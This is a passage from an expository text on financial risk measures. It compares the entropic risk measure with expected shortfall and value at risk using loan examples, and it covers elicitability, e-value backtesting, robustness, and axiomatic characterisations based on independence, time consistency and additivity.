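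Entropic value at risk fails the check, so restoring positive homogeneity in this way loses elicitability. The loan and a sure loss of 76.8 both have a value of 76.8 at the 5% level. An elicitable measure would also assign 76.8 to a fair coin flip between them. But the model of the coin flip in which a zero loss is impossible has a relative entropy of 0.68, below the limit of 3.00, and an expected loss of 77.0, so the entropic value at risk is at least 77.0.

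Expected shortfall becomes elicitable if forecasters report it together with value at risk, a result that Brehmer credits to Fissler and Ziegel. The two forecasts must be scored jointly, so a better forecast of one can compensate for a worse forecast of the other.

Even a good score may need a lot of data to distinguish two forecasters. If one manager forecasts 1.70 for every loan and another always forecasts zero, the second has the better total score after a hundred loans if none has defaulted, which happens 37% of the time. The expected difference in score is 0.0146 per loan, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the expected total difference reaches two standard deviations only after about 1,600 loans.

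### Testing a bank's forecasts

A supervisor usually has only one bank's forecasts and needs to know whether they are too low. Scores can't show this without a rival forecast. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022) explain in *E-backtesting* that such backtests are difficult because losses arrive one at a time, portfolios change constantly, and the supervisor may not know the bank's model. They use e-values, which are nonnegative amounts with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are adequate. An e-value is like the payoff on a bet of 1 against the bank.

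For the entropic measure, the acceptance rule already supplies the e-value. If the bank reports r_t before the loss L_t, the report is high enough exactly when the expected value of exp(γ(L_t − r_t)), given past information, is at most 1. The supervisor starts with capital of 1 and stakes a share b_t of it each time, chosen before the loss is known:

M_t = M_{t−1} · [1 − b_t + b_t exp(γ(L_t − r_t))].

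If all the reports are adequate, the expected value of M never rises, and the probability that M ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the supervisor can check it every day and stop at any time. The proof is the same as for Lundberg's inequality, which uses this process with b_t = 1 and a different starting value.

Suppose the bank reports the expected loss, 1.00, for every loan instead of 1.70. With b_t = 1, the logarithm of M does not rise on average, because it equals γ times the difference between total losses and total reports. The best constant share is 0.42, which makes the logarithm grow by an average of 0.0012 per loan. At this rate, M takes about 2,450 loans to reach 20. The test requires no model of the losses, but it is slow when defaults are rare.

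Backtesting expected shortfall takes more information. If the bank reports an expected shortfall of r and a value at risk of z at level α, the e-value of Wang and colleagues is

max(L − z, 0)/(α(r − z)).

Its expected value is at most 1 if z is correct and r is high enough. The coin example shows why r alone is not enough. If a statistic has an expected value of at most 1 for both the loan and the sure loss of 20, it also has an expected value of at most 1 for their mixture. It therefore can't show that a report of 20 is too low for the mixture, whose expected shortfall is 28.

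Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, avoid the need for z by adding assumptions about the losses that the entropic test does not need. Using an estimate of value at risk as z would invalidate the test, because any error in z raises the expected payoff even when r is correct, so they calculate the supervisor's capital for every plausible z and use the lowest result. For independent losses with the same distribution, a calibration sample gives the range of plausible values. For financial time series, they assume that value at risk follows a standard model of changing means and volatilities.

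Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, extend the method to any measure that is the minimum over an auxiliary number z of the expected value of a function of z and the loss L, provided the function has a lower bound for each z. For the entropic measure, this gives exp(γ(L − z))/(1 + γ(r − z)). Setting z = r gives the e-value above, so the bank does not have to report z separately.

The evidence on real data concerns expected shortfall. In *ERCIM News*, Wang describes tests of several daily forecasts for the NASDAQ Composite index from 2005 to 2021. The tests rejected forecasts based on past frequencies or normal shocks within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. They also rejected forecasts with heavier-tailed shocks, but later. They never rejected a forecast set 10% above that of the best model.

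### Sensitivity to a few observations

If a clerk records the only default in a hundred loans as 1,000 instead of 100, the entropic estimate rises from 1.70 to 539.9, the estimate of expected shortfall at the 5% level rises from 20 to 200, and value at risk stays at zero. The statistician Frank Hampel called an estimator qualitatively robust if a small change in the distribution of the data, including a small chance of an arbitrarily large error, changes the distribution of the estimate only slightly. The sample mean fails this criterion, and so does every law-invariant convex risk measure, since *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012) shows that none is more robust than the mean.

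A natural reply is that a capital requirement should react to rare, large losses. *Law-invariant risk measures* (2014) notes that Hampel's criterion for robustness would essentially prevent a risk measure from distinguishing between different tails. Value at risk is robust in the clerk's case because it is insensitive to rare, large losses, which also lets a bank ignore a possible loss of a million.

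Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle proposed a finer scale. They count two distributions as close only if the averages of |L|^p are also close, for some power p. Their index of qualitative robustness is the reciprocal of the smallest p for which a measure is robust in this sense, so a higher index means a more robust measure. The index is at most 1 for law-invariant convex measures. The expected loss and expected shortfall both reach 1, while a measure based on the p-th moment of losses above some level has an index of 1/p.

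The entropic measure has an index of zero, because two distributions can have close moments up to any power and still have very different requirements. Adding a loss of x with probability exp(−γx/2) to any position changes every moment by less and less as x grows, but by the earlier lower bound the requirement is at least x − x/2 = x/2. With γ = 0.01 and x = 10,000, the added probability is about 2 × 10⁻²² and the requirement is at least 5,000. The measure responds continuously if two distributions count as close only when their averages of exp(γ|L|) are also close. But a lender can't verify from records that these averages are close, since an event with a probability of 2 × 10⁻²² will almost certainly never appear in them.

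## Which requirements force the entropic form?

Several theorems show that only the entropic measure meets certain requirements. Most assume that losses are bounded and that the measure is monotone, cash-additive and law-invariant (it depends only on the loss's probability distribution). The table shows which risk-averse measures remain after adding one further requirement. The expected loss counts as the entropic measure with γ = 0, and the table omits technical conditions.

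| Further requirement | Measures that meet it | Positively homogeneous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Independence axiom | Entropic | Expected loss |
| Time consistency | Entropic, largest loss | Expected loss, largest loss |
| Elicitable, and also the lowest expected value of a score | Entropic | Expected loss |
| Additivity over independent losses | Averages of entropic measures with different γ | Averages of the expected and the largest loss |

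Very few positively homogeneous measures remain in any row, so it matters whether a supervisor or decision-maker has good reason to want these requirements.

### From cash additivity to the exponential

De Finetti's result concerns certainty equivalents of the form C(L) = φ⁻¹(E[φ(L)]), where φ is continuous and strictly increasing. Suppose C is cash-additive, so that C(L + c) = C(L) + c. The shifted function φ(x + c) has the certainty equivalent C(L + c) − c, which is again C(L). Two functions that give every loss the same certainty equivalent can differ only in their zero point and their scale, so

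φ(x + c) = a(c)φ(x) + b(c).

We can choose the zero point so that φ(0) = 0. Setting x = 0 then gives b(c) = φ(c). Exchanging x and c does not change the left side, so

a(c)φ(x) + φ(c) = a(x)φ(c) + φ(x).

The ratio (a(x) − 1)/φ(x) therefore has the same value k for every x other than zero. If k is zero, then φ(x + c) = φ(x) + φ(c), and the only continuous functions with this property are linear. If k is not zero, substituting a = 1 + kφ into the equation gives a(x + c) = a(x)a(c). Then a(x) = exp(γx) for some γ, and φ(x) = (exp(γx) − 1)/k. The certainty equivalent is then (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)].

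A negative γ describes someone who likes risk, and convexity excludes it. Positive homogeneity excludes every γ except zero.

A supervisor has a good reason to want cash additivity, since capital is a sure amount of money. It is less obvious why a capital requirement should be a certainty equivalent.

### The independence axiom

One reason comes from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Its independence axiom requires a person to rank two losses the same way even if a coin toss, possibly biased, may replace whichever one they choose with the same third loss. Together with a continuity condition, this implies that the person maximises expected utility, and so has a certainty equivalent of de Finetti's form. If the certainty equivalent is also cash additive, the utility function must be linear or exponential. Strzalecki's theorem on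 distrust of a model uses the sure-thing principle in much the same way.

Blier-Wong and colleagues use a version that involves only fair coins, which they call Fair-Coin Independence. Let B be 1 if an independent fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Then, for all losses L, M and Z,

ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) if and only if ρ(BL + (1 − B)Z) ≤ ρ(BM + (1 − B)Z).

Expected shortfall violates this. At the 5% level, the loan that loses 100 with probability 1% has an expected shortfall of 20, so a lender would rather accept a sure loss of 15. Now suppose the lender faces the chosen loss only if the coin lands heads, and otherwise loses nothing. The loan's default probability falls to 0.5% and its expected shortfall to 10. An even chance of losing 15 still has an expected shortfall of 15, so the lender now prefers the loan.

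Under the entropic measure, the coin toss has the requirement

(1/γ) log(½ exp(γe_γ(L)) + ½ exp(γe_γ(Z))).

This depends on L only through e_γ(L) and rises with it, so the ranking cannot change. With γ = 0.01, e_γ is 1.70 for the loan, which is therefore worse than a sure loss of 1.60. With the toss included, the values are 0.86 and 0.80, so the loan is still worse. A similar toss reversed this choice in an earlier example, but the person there distrusted only the default probability and valued the toss at its expected loss, whereas the entropic measure treats the toss like any other risk.

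Only the expected loss satisfies both Fair-Coin Independence and positive homogeneity, as a short calculation shows. Let k be the requirement for an even chance of losing 1. If the measure is homogeneous and cash-additive, the requirement for a fair toss between losing x and losing a larger amount y is x + k(y − x). Fair-Coin Independence lets us replace either result of a toss with the sure loss that has the same requirement, without changing the requirement for the toss.

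A one-in-four chance of losing 1 is a toss between losing nothing and an even chance of losing 1, so it needs k². A three-in-four chance is a toss between a sure loss of 1 and an even chance of it, so it needs k + k(1 − k) = 2k − k². A toss between these two bets is again an even chance of losing 1. Therefore

k = k² + k(2k − 2k²) = 3k² − 2k³.

The solutions are 0, ½ and 1. A sure loss of 1 is worse than no loss, so by Fair-Coin Independence an even chance of losing 1 lies strictly between the two, and k must be ½. The measure therefore assigns every fair toss the average of its two results. Repeated tosses can approximate any bounded loss as closely as we like, so the measure is the expected loss.

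The argument for independence is that the choice between L and M matters only if the coin lands heads, so the outcome on tails should not affect it. A lender who violates the axiom may also want to change a plan partway through. In the example with expected shortfall, the lender chooses the loan before the toss but would switch to the sure loss after seeing heads.

A supervisor can reply that a bank has to hold its capital before the coin lands. If the aim is to limit the average loss in the worst 5% of all cases, the loan's overall default probability matters, and the toss halves it. The reversal follows from that aim, so for this supervisor it is not a mistake. The argument for independence is therefore stronger for someone planning a series of choices than for someone setting a single capital requirement.

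### Choosing between expected shortfall and the entropic measure

Blier-Wong and colleagues place Fair-Coin Independence within a wider system of axioms. Their main new axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation, concerns two institutions that must divide two losses by tossing a coin. Before the toss, they can agree on a payment that depends on how the coin lands. Under the axiom, the best such payment must bring each institution's requirement down to the average of the requirements for the two losses.

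Suppose one of two banks must take on ten loans to the same borrower, and the other takes none. With γ = 0.01, their entropic requirements are 539.9 and 0, which average 270.0. If a coin toss decides which bank takes the loans, each bank's requirement before the toss is 471.1. If the banks agree beforehand that the one without the loans will pay the other 270.0, each bank's requirement is 270.0 both before the toss and after it, whatever the result.

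Expected shortfall also satisfies the axiom. At the 5% level and without any payment, each bank needs 100 before the toss, the average of 200 and 0. Value at risk fails it. At the 0.5% level, a single loan needs 100, but after a toss each bank has only a 0.5% chance of facing a default, so neither bank needs any capital, although the average of the two requirements is 50.

Under the other three axioms, a sure loss requires capital exactly equal to the loss, a larger loss never requires less capital, and spreading out a loss without changing its mean never lowers the requirement. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that the measures satisfying all four axioms are exactly the optimized certainty equivalents whose penalty never falls as the uncovered loss grows. Cash additivity and convexity follow from the axioms.

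Adding one more axiom narrows this family to one of its two best-known members. Positive homogeneity leaves only weighted averages of the expected loss and expected shortfall, while Fair-Coin Independence leaves only the entropic measures. Supervisors rarely assign losses by lot, so Fair-Coin Independence is probably more useful for comparing the two within one system than as a practical reason to adopt either.

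### Law invariance and time consistency

A lender who changes plans after a coin toss also violates time consistency. Föllmer (2014) shows in *Spatial Risk Measures and their Local Specification* that this requirement is closely related to independence.

Suppose a lender will learn whether it faces loss L or loss Z, but nothing else about either loss. By law invariance, its requirement will then be ρ(L) or ρ(Z), respectively. By time consistency, today's requirement is the risk of this later requirement, so it depends on L only through ρ(L). Because the measure is monotone, replacing L with a riskier loss cannot lower today's requirement. This is the independence axiom, and the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of de Finetti complete the proof.

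Föllmer needs consistency at only one intermediate date, as long as there is enough randomness before and after that date to produce any distribution. He also assumes convexity and a continuity condition, and requires strictly more capital for a position that never loses less than another and sometimes loses more.

Five years earlier, Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved a similar theorem without assuming convexity or continuity. They assumed that each period brings new, independent randomness, that the measure is consistent in every period, and that any possible loss needs some capital. Their proof builds complicated losses out of small coin tosses.

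Let η be the capital required for a coin toss that loses or gains 1 with equal probability. A lender who is paid η to accept each toss needs no capital for it. Time consistency then implies that the capital required for a series of such tosses is just the starting loss, whatever rule the lender uses to stop, provided the number of tosses is bounded.

With γ = 0.01, η is 0.005. Suppose the lender starts with a loss of 1.70 and keeps tossing until the total loss is close to 0 or 100. The chance of reaching 100 first is 1%, so the final loss has almost the same distribution as the loan. By law invariance, the requirement for the loan must therefore be about 1.70. Smaller tosses make the approximation more accurate, and the same method can reproduce any bounded loss. The requirement for very small tosses therefore determines γ, which in turn determines the requirement for every other bounded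 loss.

Positive homogeneity is incompatible with the entropic form, except in two extreme cases. If a toss for 1 needs 0.5 under a homogeneous measure, a toss for 0.01 needs 0.005. An entropic measure gives the first amount with γ = 1.22 and the second with γ = 122. But the same losses can be built from either kind of toss, so both must imply the same γ. This is possible only if γ is zero or infinite, and Kupper and Schachermayer conclude that the only coherent measures in their theorem are the expected loss and the largest loss. Föllmer's stricter assumptions also exclude the largest loss.

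Someone who wants a homogeneous measure can give up law invariance instead, for example by applying expected shortfall to its own later values.

One can instead require only the two weaker forms of consistency that concern whether a position is acceptable. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Stefan Weber that law-invariant convex measures with both properties are shortfall risk measures.

This wider class includes a family of coherent measures called expectiles. An expectile weighs losses beyond the capital more heavily than unused capital. If the weight is 19, the requirement m for the loan solves

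19 × 0.01 × (100 − m) = 0.99m,

so m is 16.1. Ten loans to the same borrower need 161. The weaker requirement is probably enough for a supervisor who only needs to decide which positions are acceptable. A lender who uses dynamic programming to compare plans needs the stronger one.

Föllmer notes that the strong form excludes many plausible measures, and asks how it could be relaxed. He also applies it to networks of institutions, rather than to time. Suppose a supervisor assesses each institution given the state of all the others, and wants these assessments to be consistent for every group of institutions. If each assessment depends only on conditional distributions, then under his technical conditions the assessments must all be entropic with the same γ.

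### Forecasts and minimum scores

Elicitability concerns the forecast that minimises an expected score. In *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall*, Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021) study the minimum expected score, and call it a Bayes risk measure if the best forecast is cash-additive. As seen earlier with optimized certainty equivalents, value at risk is the best forecast when expected shortfall is the minimum expected score, while the entropic measure can be both the best forecast and the minimum.

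Embrechts and colleagues prove that entropic risk measures are the only monetary risk measures that are both elicitable and Bayes. The proof uses the different restrictions that the two properties place on a measure's values for coin tosses.

If a measure is Bayes, the requirement for a coin toss between two losses is at least the average of their separate requirements. This is because a forecaster who sees how the coin lands can choose a different forecast for each loss, which can only lower the expected score. If a measure is elicitable, a coin toss between two losses with the same requirement also has that requirement. Under some regularity conditions, this implies that the supervisor accepts a loss L when E[ℓ(L)] ≤ 0, for some increasing function ℓ with ℓ(0) = 0.

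For a smooth ℓ, we can derive the exponential form from these two facts. Take a loss L with a requirement of zero and replace it, with a small probability t, by a sure loss of m. The requirement starts to rise with t at the rate

ℓ(m)/E[ℓ′(L)].

When t reaches 1, the requirement is m. Since the measure is Bayes, the requirement is a concave function of t, so its initial rate must be at least m. Applying this to values of m slightly above and slightly below zero shows that E[ℓ′(L)] = ℓ′(0) whenever E[ℓ(L)] = 0. This can hold for every such L only if

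ℓ′(x) = ℓ′(0) + γℓ(x)

for some constant γ. The solutions are linear if γ is zero and exponential otherwise. Blier-Wong and colleagues use the theorem to complete their own proof, since optimized certainty equivalents have the Bayes property for coin tosses and Fair-Coin Independence implies the other one.

Among coherent risk measures, positive homogeneity separates the Bayes risk measures from the elicitable ones, leaving only the expected loss in both groups. Embrechts and colleagues show that the coherent Bayes risk measures are weighted averages of the expected loss and expected shortfall. The coherent elicitable measures are expectiles.

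A supervisor may not need both properties in one measure. Embrechts and colleagues argue that the lowest expected score makes more sense as a capital requirement than the best forecast, because it can be read as a penalty for bearing risk. Elicitability helps a bank compare forecasts, but Acerbi and Székely, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, consider it irrelevant to the choice of a regulatory standard. They propose three tests of expected shortfall that are more powerful than the Basel test for value at risk. Since supervisors can test expected shortfall without elicitability, this theorem is a weaker reason to choose the entropic measure than the theorem on time consistency.

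### Additivity over independent losses

Gerber proved that, among premiums based on expected utility, only the linear and exponential ones add up over independent risks. Without expected utility, there are more possibilities. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, show that a monotone, law-invariant measure that equals c for a sure loss of c is additive over independent bounded losses if and only if it is a weighted average of entropic measures:

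ρ(L) = ∫ e_γ(L) dμ(γ).

The weights μ are unique and can fall on negative values of γ and on the limiting cases, the smallest and largest losses. If the measure is risk-averse, all the weight is on values of γ from zero to infinity.

Marc Goovaerts, Rob Kaas, Roger Laeven and Qihe Tang derived the same formula in 2004 from a stronger assumption, that a loss with a higher entropic requirement at every γ must have a higher risk. Mu and colleagues show that this assumption follows from ordinary monotonicity and additivity.

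Suppose one position loses 100 with probability one third and otherwise nothing, while another has a result spread evenly between a loss of 40 and a gain of 60. The second is more likely to lose something, with a probability of 40%, so the first is not worse at every level of loss. Suppose each position also includes an independent coin toss that wins or loses 20. The first is then at least as likely as the second to exceed any given loss, so by monotonicity it has at least as high a risk. Additivity lets us subtract the risk of the toss from both sides, so the same holds for the original positions.

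Mu and colleagues prove that a suitable independent risk always exists if one loss has a strictly higher entropic requirement than the other at every γ, including the limiting cases. They construct it from a very wide normal distribution with its tails cut off. An additive measure therefore depends only on the curve of e_γ(L) against γ, and adding two curves adds the corresponding values of the measure. A standard theorem on linear functionals then shows that the measure is the weighted average.

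Most of these averages violate the stronger requirements. If a lender gives equal weight to γ = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the loan requires capital of 27.5, so it ranks above a sure loss of 28. If the chosen loss counts only when a fair coin lands heads, the loan requires 23.8 and the sure loss only 17.9, which reverses the ranking. Additivity therefore does not imply independence or time consistency, although Kupper and Schachermayer note that law invariance and time consistency together imply additivity.

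A large organisation has a practical reason to want additivity. Suppose one office of a bank uses γ = 0.1 and pays 50 to insure a loan whose risk it measures at 53.99. Another office uses γ = 0.001 and accepts 1.10 to insure an identical loan to an independent borrower, whose risk it measures at 1.05. The bank has paid a net 48.90 and is still exposed to one such loan. Mu and colleagues prove that two offices making independent decisions can always avoid such results only if both use the same additive measure. A similar argument applies to a person whose choices should not depend on wealth or on independent background risks.

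An insurer that expects pooling to reduce its capital has a reason to reject additivity, as the comparison with expected shortfall showed. The only risk-averse measures that are both additive and positively homogeneous are weighted averages of the expected loss and the largest loss. Multiplying every loss by λ moves the weight on each γ to λγ, so a homogeneous measure can put weight only on γ = 0, which gives the expected loss, and γ = ∞, which gives the largest loss. With a weight of 1% on the largest loss, the loan needs 1.99 and ten loans to one borrower need 19.9. But the requirement is infinite for any loss without an upper limit, including a normally distributed one.

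Even fewer additive measures qualify if the measure must also be finite for heavy-tailed losses. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019) proves that the expected loss is the only monotone additive measure that is finite for every loss with a finite mean. The expected loss is also the only measure possible if additivity must hold for dependent losses, a result that *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) uses to analyze how people make several decisions separately. Under such a measure, two loans to the same borrower could not count as riskier than two loans to independent borrowers.
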